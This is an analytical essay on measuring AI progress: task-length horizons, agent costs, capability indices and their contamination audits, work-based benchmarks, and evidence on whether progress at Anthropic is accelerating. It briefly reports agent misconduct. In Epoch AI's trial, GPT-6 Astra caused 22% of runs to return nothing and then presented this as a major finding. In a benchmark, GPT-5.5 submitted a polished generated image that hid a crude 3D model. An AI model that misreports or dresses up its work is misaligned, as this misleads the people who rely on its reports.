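| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can draw METR's curve through each month's pair of figures by treating the two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. So Naam seems to be right about reliable work, but the 50% horizon was growing nearly as fast as on METR's chart. However, each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% figures extend the curves to tasks far shorter than either band.

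At OpenAI, too, success depended on the type of job as well as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing software for running models.

Kwa accepts that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length. He also warns that halving how often a person has to step in may not halve the work, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

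### Whether spending explains the trend

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it lets agents keep working until more spending no longer helps. Longer horizons could therefore come partly from higher spending. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposes checking this with an hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the time a person would need. If a two-hour task costs $20 to attempt, the hourly cost is $10. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and total costs both triple, but if costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people as they take on longer tasks.

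Ord read the costs off a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results in 2025. Each agent's hourly cost was lowest at a particular task length, and beyond that, extra spending added less and less to the length of task it could complete. At their cheapest, xAI's Grok 4 cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 about $40, while a human engineer cost about $120. Agents were much more expensive near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off, and GPT-5's cost rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour, even though it would fail half the time.

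Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that increasingly expensive inference was driving part of METR's trend, and that practical use would lag further behind it over time. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and the OpenAI prices were estimates that may have been several times too high. He also didn't plot hourly costs against release dates, so his comparison doesn't directly show that costs were rising.

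Researchers could test Ord's argument by capping an agent's spending on each task at a fixed share of what it would cost to pay a person to do it, and then recalculating the doubling time. If higher spending relative to human wages has caused most of the growth in horizons, that growth should be much slower under the cap.

But such a cap would let the budget double whenever the task length doubles, so total spending could keep rising. The result would also depend on whose time sets the human cost. An agent that costs a tenth as much as a contractor may cost as much as a maintainer who works ten times faster. And even with a cap on spending, the tasks would still have clean instructions and automatic scoring.

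There are two replies to Ord. First, a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much, because it can produce something that several shorter tasks can't. Second, high costs may not last. By Epoch AI's average, the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If the cost of completing tasks of a given length falls as fast, AI that costs ten times as much as a human on a task today will match the human price in about 11 months. Ord allows for such a wait, but argues that it could keep getting longer. That depends on whether agents' costs fall as quickly on long tasks as on test questions, which the benchmark data don't show.

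METR has since tried to compare AI with people directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. METR used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that they spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

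The contest was a hard test because the agents started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times. It is also only one task, and the cost of the human work is very uncertain. Still, it measures the budget at which a person becomes the cheaper choice, which METR's original chart of task horizons doesn't show.

Total spending on agents is rising where people use them most. According to TechRadar, OpenAI estimates that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. The October figure is two and a half times the cost of eight hours of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour, though the agents may have done far more than a person does in a day.

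## Checking an indicator against a fuller measure

Price, coverage and task length are only useful as signs of general progress if they agree with a fuller measure. An indicator can agree with it in some ways and not in others, so there are four separate tests:

- ranking: the indicator puts systems in the same order as the fuller measure
- spacing: the gaps between systems are in the same proportion on both
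- prediction: the indicator's trend forecasts later scores on the fuller measure
- targeting: the indicator still passes the other tests once developers are trying to improve it

Vocabulary size could not even rank the speech recognisers tested on Resource Management, because they all used the same 1,000 words while the error rate fell fivefold. Using an indicator as a target is also a problem, because improving a number, such as the number of languages a system supports, is often easier than improving what it stands for. This problem is known as Goodhart's law.

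Ranking is the easiest of the four to check. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which (without ties) is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With five systems, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical rankings gives 0.9.

But a perfect rank correlation says nothing about rates. Here are five invented models, with the percentage of tasks each completes on a narrow test (the indicator) and on a broad one (the fuller measure):

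| Model | Released | Indicator | Fuller measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | January 2024 | 10% | 10% |
| Q | July 2024 | 20% | 18% |
| R | January 2025 | 30% | 24% |
| S | July 2025 | 40% | 28% |
| T | January 2026 | 50% | 30% |

The rank correlation is 1, but the indicator rises by 20 points a year and the fuller measure by an average of only 10. The fuller measure also slows down, rising by just 6 points in the final year, while the indicator rises steadily. The ordinary correlation coefficient takes the distances between values into account, but it is still 0.97, so it barely reflects these differences either.

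### How many benchmarks become one scale

No single benchmark can serve as the fuller measure for long, because old ones saturate and new ones have no scores for old models. A capability scale solves this by estimating one number per model from all its scores. Zhu's scale, which underlies the hedonic price index, uses 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The equation comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams:

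logit(s) = a(θ − d) + error

- s is a model's score on one benchmark, as a proportion between 0 and 1
- logit(s) is ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer
- θ is the model's ability
- d is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%
- a is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise with ability

On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 score about 50%, 73% and 88%.

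Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 27% on this benchmark, which gives it an ability of −1, and a later model scores 88%, which gives it an ability of 2. The later model scores 12% on a harder benchmark. If the harder benchmark also has a discrimination of 1, its difficulty must be 4. A new model that scores 73% on it then has an ability of 5, six units more than the old model.

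The weak point is the discrimination of the harder benchmark, because estimating it takes several models scored on both benchmarks, and here there is only one. An error in the discrimination stretches or compresses the scale. If it is 2 instead of 1, the same scores imply a difficulty of 3 and put the new model at 3.5, which is 4.5 units above the old one. The three models stay in the same order, but measured progress is a quarter smaller.

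Zhu used ten anchor benchmarks to link older and newer models. Each had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separated recent models. Zhu estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the anchors first, then held them fixed while estimating everything else. Fixing the anchors stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but any fault in an anchor then affects the ability estimates of all the models. Developers had reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

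### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the approach from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. This means progress with reasoning models was more than twice as fast only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

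The ECI's own trend passes a rough prediction test. The record-setting reasoning models scored 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024), 142.7 (o1, December 2024), 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025) and 147.1 (o3, April 2025). A line through these four scores rises by 15.6 points a year and predicts about 156 for mid-November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Four scores are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the forecast wasn't completely blind because estimates for old models can shift when new results come in.

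The ranges are wide compared with the gaps between neighbouring models. For example, o1's range of 140.9 to 143.7 overlaps with Gemini 2.5 Pro's range of 142.6 to 147.3. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. According to its *Our latest work*, this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

Any combined score also depends on which tests go into it. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, follows two models through three versions of Artificial Analysis's index that appeared within about a week in September 2026:

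| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Neither model had changed. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA-Diamond because it was saturated, and version 4.3 added tests of command-line work and workflow automation, which suit Astra. Over these updates, Artificial Analysis also raised the share of secret tests from 20% to 45% to guard against contamination. A change that makes an index harder to target can therefore make the gaps between models' scores unreliable, at least until someone rescores the older models.

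### Zhu's audit

Zhu preregistered an audit of the capability scale, partly to look for signs of contamination. On a contaminated benchmark, models that could have seen the questions should do better than their results on other benchmarks predict. The main test compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. But seven of the ten anchor benchmarks are older than nearly all the models in the data, so they have almost no earlier models to compare with later ones.

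A second test grouped models by the year they came out. It asked whether a benchmark's difficulty seemed to differ between the groups for models of equal ability, after allowing for the way scores bunch up near the maximum. Nine anchors had enough models for this test, and six of them behaved differently by release year:

- MMLU and GPQA-Diamond
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense
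- ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI)

This pattern is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years also differ in how developers trained them.

These are the six anchors whose removal hardly changed Zhu's ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but lowered the estimated fall in prices. The table gives the yearly fall in log price at constant quality on the full scale and on the one rebuilt without them:

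| How Zhu handled uncertainty about ability | All ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average for models that appeared in the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model (the method chosen in advance) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

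In the first row, a 59% yearly fall in price becomes a 32% fall. In the last row, the interval for the difference includes zero, so the method chosen in advance does not establish the change.

The change comes from the spacing of the scale. The average ability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six anchors. But when Zhu treated the estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable cost 2.7 times as much on the full scale and only 1.6 times as much on the reduced one, so the same gain in ability is worth much less. The trend in this premium also reverses, with the log premium falling from 1.24 to 0.63 over the period with all ten anchors but rising from 0.27 to 0.49 without the six.

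The lower rates are not clean either, because the four remaining anchors have problems too. Zhu's main test could assess only three anchors, and it flagged all three: WeirdML, a mock version of the AIME competition, and METR's time horizons. They stayed on the reduced scale because Zhu based the exclusions on the second test, which cleared WeirdML and the mock AIME and had too few recent models to judge METR's time horizons. The fourth, a set of hard competition problems called MATH Level 5, passed the second test only narrowly (p = 0.059).

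Those three flags may reflect a change in the kind of model being tested rather than faults in the benchmarks. All three benchmarks came out between December 2024 and March 2025, when reasoning models were spreading, so comparing models from before and after also means comparing two kinds of model. The same doubt applies to the six that Zhu removed. The audit shows that the price index depends heavily on the choice of anchors, without establishing which are reliable.

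Zhu also compared the full scale with outside measures. Its rank correlation was 0.930 with the ECI across 504 models and −0.700 with Chatbot Arena rank, which is based on people's preferences, across 69 models. The second figure is negative because the best model has rank 1. Ability also rose with release date, with a correlation of 0.880.

These checks are weak, as Zhu acknowledges, because almost any competent measure would pass them. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so two measures can agree closely just because both rise over time. The scores behind Zhu's scale also come from Epoch AI's own collection, so the comparison with the ECI is not very independent. Most importantly, the checks test only ranking. Two scales with a correlation of 0.998 gave estimates of the log price fall that differed by more than a factor of two, so a correlation of 0.930 doesn't show whether the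 spacing between scores is right.

Agreement was weaker in a stricter check. For five benchmarks with records for individual questions, Zhu fitted a separate scale to each benchmark's questions and compared the resulting model rankings with those on the main scale. The median correlation was 0.728, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098, so a model's general ability barely predicts how it ranks on them. Zhu couldn't settle whether ability is one quantity or several, because too few models had taken the same tests.

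### From test scores to real work

A capability scale could pass all these checks and still measure only how good models are at benchmarks. Two benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work more closely, but they have little influence on Zhu's scale, which includes scores for only 11 models on one and 12 on the other.

One fuller measure is GDPval, built by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compare the model's finished document, spreadsheet or design with one made by a person. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models were improving roughly linearly and approaching the quality of experts' work.

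OpenAI has since built an internal successor benchmark with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this benchmark than GPT-6 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens. A gain alone doesn't show how close the model is to a professional. OpenAI also trained the new model to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. This is useful to customers but makes the targeting test harder to judge, since OpenAI designs both the model and the benchmark.

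The second, the Remote Labor Index, uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. A project counts as automated if human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, according to Jones's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

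The best result rose from six of the index's 240 projects to 38. The rise is too large to be chance, but it isn't entirely due to better models. The newer agents worked in a stronger setup, in which a second AI criticised each piece of work and the first revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge and found a real case of good ranking with bad spacing. It set the judge's threshold so that its average for four earlier models matched the human figure of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer ones:

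| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's ranking agreed well with the human one, at 0.90. But the gain from the earlier models to Opus 4.8 was 5 points according to human judges and about 16 according to the AI judge, so anyone relying on the AI judge would have overestimated progress threefold. This is partly because judging requires opening the files in professional software, which current agents do badly. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge that looks only at the picture will miss.

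Both benchmarks still leave out much of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work.

Researchers also disagree about which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because many tasks will never justify paying for the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and leaves out government and real estate. Coverage indicators have the same weighting problem. Their choice makes sense for tracking the best models, but would give a poor estimate of AI's effect on the average worker.

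### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting 65% of the required criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The same two models tied on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis's index, so the index and trial results are consistent for this pair.

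But Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so 65% doesn't mean that the models can do 65% of the work. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, produced a cluttered one, while the human designer's was simple and clear.

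A model can earn substantial partial credit while finishing few tasks. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 90% per criterion, it will meet all ten 35% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, but the pattern is similar on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from long office projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. Partial credit can therefore rise steadily for a long time while a model produces almost no usable work, before the amount of usable work increases suddenly.

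Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. The ECI may well rank models correctly, but it doesn't show how high a model must score before an employer would accept its work.

This is a trial at one small research organisation, so the results may not apply to other workplaces. The average score will also understate progress if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered. Epoch AI has already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. Anyone following the score over time would also need to count the removed tasks.

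### Task length and price against fuller measures

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is the one direct comparison between task length and a capability scale. It found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both measures show that progress sped up that year, but by different amounts. If each doubling of task length were worth a fixed number of ECI points, the two accelerations would be the same size. METR's enlarged set of tasks may have narrowed the difference.

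Since 2024, METR's time horizons have doubled every 89 to 109 days, depending on the task set, and the ECI has risen by 14 points a year, so each doubling has corresponded to about 3.4 to 4.2 ECI points. This conversion compares two trend lines over slightly different periods, so it shouldn't be used to predict an individual model's time horizon from its ECI score.

Zhu's scale can't provide a separate check on task length, because METR's time horizons are one of its anchors, but the Remote Labor Index can. The Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took the professional and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas METR's method relies on them falling. Current models still can't do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, yet agents can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that takes a person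 hours. Success rates are still low, so a clearer pattern could emerge later. For now, task length works as a measure of difficulty within software but not across this wider range of remote work.

There seems to be no comparable study for price. Zhu takes a capability scale for granted and uses it to adjust prices, without testing whether price moves with the scale. The threshold studies rely on single benchmarks.

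The published figures allow one rough check. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index was flat from January to July 2026. Opus 4.6, released in February, automated 4.2% of the Remote Labor Index, and by mid-year Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. The better setup may explain part of that increase, but the price index reflected none of it. The index can work correctly and still miss such an improvement, because a model that is much better and correspondingly more expensive leaves the price of a given level of quality unchanged. Several months of flat quality-adjusted prices are therefore poor evidence that AI has stopped improving.

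## What the indicators say about the pace of progress

People often confuse three claims about an indicator: that it is improving, that it is improving at a certain rate, and that the rate is changing. Two measurements can be enough to show improvement if the gap between them is clearly larger than the measurement error. Estimating a rate also requires accurate dates and a scale on which the size of a difference is meaningful. Showing acceleration requires estimating two rates and comparing them.

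A change in the pace of progress is harder to measure precisely than the overall pace. Suppose an analyst has evenly spaced measurements with equal random errors and fits one straight line to the whole period. If the analyst instead fits a separate line to each half, each line has half the points over half the time, so the uncertainty in each slope is about 2.8 times as large (√8). Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the uncertainty by another √2, which makes the uncertainty in the change of pace four times the uncertainty in the overall pace.

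### How an acceleration can appear or disappear

Here is an invented series of record scores on some index:

| January | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record score | 100 | 110 | 112 | 114 | 124 | 134 |

An analyst who starts the series in 2022 finds that scores rose 2 points a year until 2024 and 10 points a year afterwards, a fivefold acceleration. Starting in 2021 raises the earlier rate to 4.7 points a year, so the pace only doubles. Scores also rose 10 points between 2021 and 2022, so the recent pace isn't new.

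The timing of a single release can affect the measured pace just as much. If the model that scored 134 had come out a month later, the record in January 2026 would still have been 124, and the rise since 2024 would have averaged 5 points a year.

Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, and fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. The later Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the trend. Because it didn't beat Mythos Preview, a series of record scores leaves out Opus 4.7 and shows only the jump.

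A change in the makeup of a total can also make its growth accelerate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold.

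An index can hide an acceleration in a similar way. Suppose scores on all its tests rise by 10 points a year until half the tests are saturated. If progress on the other half then doubles to 20 points a year, the average still rises by 10 points a year.

### Kurzweil's forecast of computing per dollar

Kurzweil's forecasts for computing are a good test of all three claims because the date of one forecast has now passed. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023.

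The type of calculation matters. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counted the simple calculations in a neural network's connections, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. The closest match today is low-precision arithmetic on a graphics card. Nvidia launched its GeForce RTX 4090 in October 2022 at $1,599. Kurzweil worked in constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,700 in 2023, so the card just fits the budget if the buyer already has a computer to put it in. These are its peak speeds:

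| Type of calculation | Operations per second | Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 240-fold |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 30-fold |
| 4-bit integer | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 15-fold |

The 8-bit figure is probably the fairest, though still a little generous. Nvidia counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while one of Kurzweil's connection calculations arguably includes both, which would double every shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold shortfall would close in about eight and a half years, and the forecast would come true in about 2031.

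Most of the error came from the acceleration that Kurzweil expected. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that computing per dollar doubled every three years early in the century and about every year by the end. The curve he fitted is

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives 2.5 × 10⁹ for the year 2000, growing 1.8-fold a year, with the yearly factor rising to 2.1 by 2023. If growth had stayed at the 2000 rate, computing per dollar would have reached about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ by October 2022, within a factor of two of the card's 8-bit speed. So computing per dollar kept growing exponentially at roughly the 2000 rate, without speeding up. Even this comparison overstates the growth a little, because the switch from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic accounts for an eightfold gain.

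Kurzweil also had a theory of why growth should accelerate. In his model, computing per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the total computing in use. With constant spending, this gives exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. But the model leaves out diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more work than the last. Spending on computing did grow, but the predicted acceleration did not appear, which suggests that this omission was serious.

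The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi had raised a related objection in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Tuomi pointed out that people had applied it to several quantities, including processor speed and computing per dollar, with doubling times of 12, 18 or 24 months. He argued that the common versions didn't fit the data and were a misleading guide to the future. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that his own argument concerned computing per dollar across many technologies rather than components on a chip, and that growth with a different doubling time would still be exponential.

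That reply is a fair defence of exponential growth, but not of the dates. Going from 2.5 × 10⁹ to 2 × 10¹⁶ takes about 23 doublings, which would finish in 2023 if each took 12 months, in 2034 if each took 18, and in 2046 if each took 24. Kurzweil had argued that even large errors in his estimate of the brain would move the date by only a few years. A tenfold error moves it by three years at the growth rate his curve gives for 2023, but by almost six at 1.49-fold a year.

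### What computing says about ability

Kurzweil did better on supercomputers, which he expected to reach his figure for the brain by 2010. In 2012, Sequoia, a US government machine, had a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, but nobody had software that would let it hold a conversation. By 2023, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips had about the same speed in less demanding 8-bit arithmetic and could run a capable chatbot. The main change between 2012 and 2023 was in how people built and trained models.

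Kurzweil wrote that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that software mattered too. He thought the most compelling way to get that software was to scan the brain and copy its design, and he expected tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to do the scanning by about 2030. Language models came instead from training on huge amounts of text. He also expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s. That forecast was perhaps a few years early, but much closer than one would expect given that the method he favored hasn't worked yet.

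It is doubtful that particular abilities generally even require Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single high-end gaming card, which is far slower than that, could run models as good as the best ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. Many abilities therefore arrived before the hardware he associated with them, though this doesn't show that such a card could match a person at everything. The computing needed for a given result also keeps falling, so a fixed amount of computing can't be used to date an ability's arrival.

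### Tests for acceleration since 2023

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most systematic public search for a change in the pace of progress. It covers four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. Because the time horizons are on a logarithmic scale, a steady doubling of task length counts as a constant pace.

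Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they forecast later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the forecast errors, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main test was the error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether dropping a single observation changed which curve forecast best, and whether more frequent releases could make progress look faster.

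On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves with continuous acceleration also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. A single shift to a faster steady pace looks similar to a pace that keeps rising over two years, but the two lead to very different forecasts over ten.

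WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, so there is good evidence of an acceleration in 2024 only for that kind of work.

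### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration may have followed in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and saw internal data on benchmarks, training and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

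The main public evidence is the AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the difference. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which is the same problem as starting the invented series in 2022. If the true earlier pace was 20% higher than measured, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

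The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Infobae notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with only the public models, one could still argue for a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. He thinks the internal models rule that out. They are evidence against it, but outsiders can't test them.

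METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without that help Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before. The split is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

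Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and making one person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, since the work may still have to wait for experiments or other people.

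Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Anthropic also denied a few of METR's requests for data.

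Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the team still disagreed. The team had good reason to expect no large acceleration, because diminishing returns normally mean that research needs ever more input to keep the same pace. But METR's access gave it information outside analysts lack. In its second review, of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

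METR says its estimate may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, or too low because there is evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, so it isn't confident about that either.

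Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, since almost every version of the analysis suggests it. The factor of two is much less certain and applies only to Anthropic. The lower figure for all developers is also consistent with Anthropic partly catching up to a pace that others had already reached.

### How long open models take to catch up

Lag is measured in time instead of points or dollars. An analyst calculates it by finding when a closed model, one whose parameters its developer keeps private, first matched the best open-weight model's score. Lag can also measure how long an ability takes to become available on hardware that people own. Epoch AI found that this takes a year or less for gaming cards.

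*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. A lag on general scores can therefore be a poor guide to when a particular ability, such as finding security flaws, will become freely available.

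The lag on the Artificial Analysis index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a line through it in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The line reached zero on 3 December, the day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months throughout the period.

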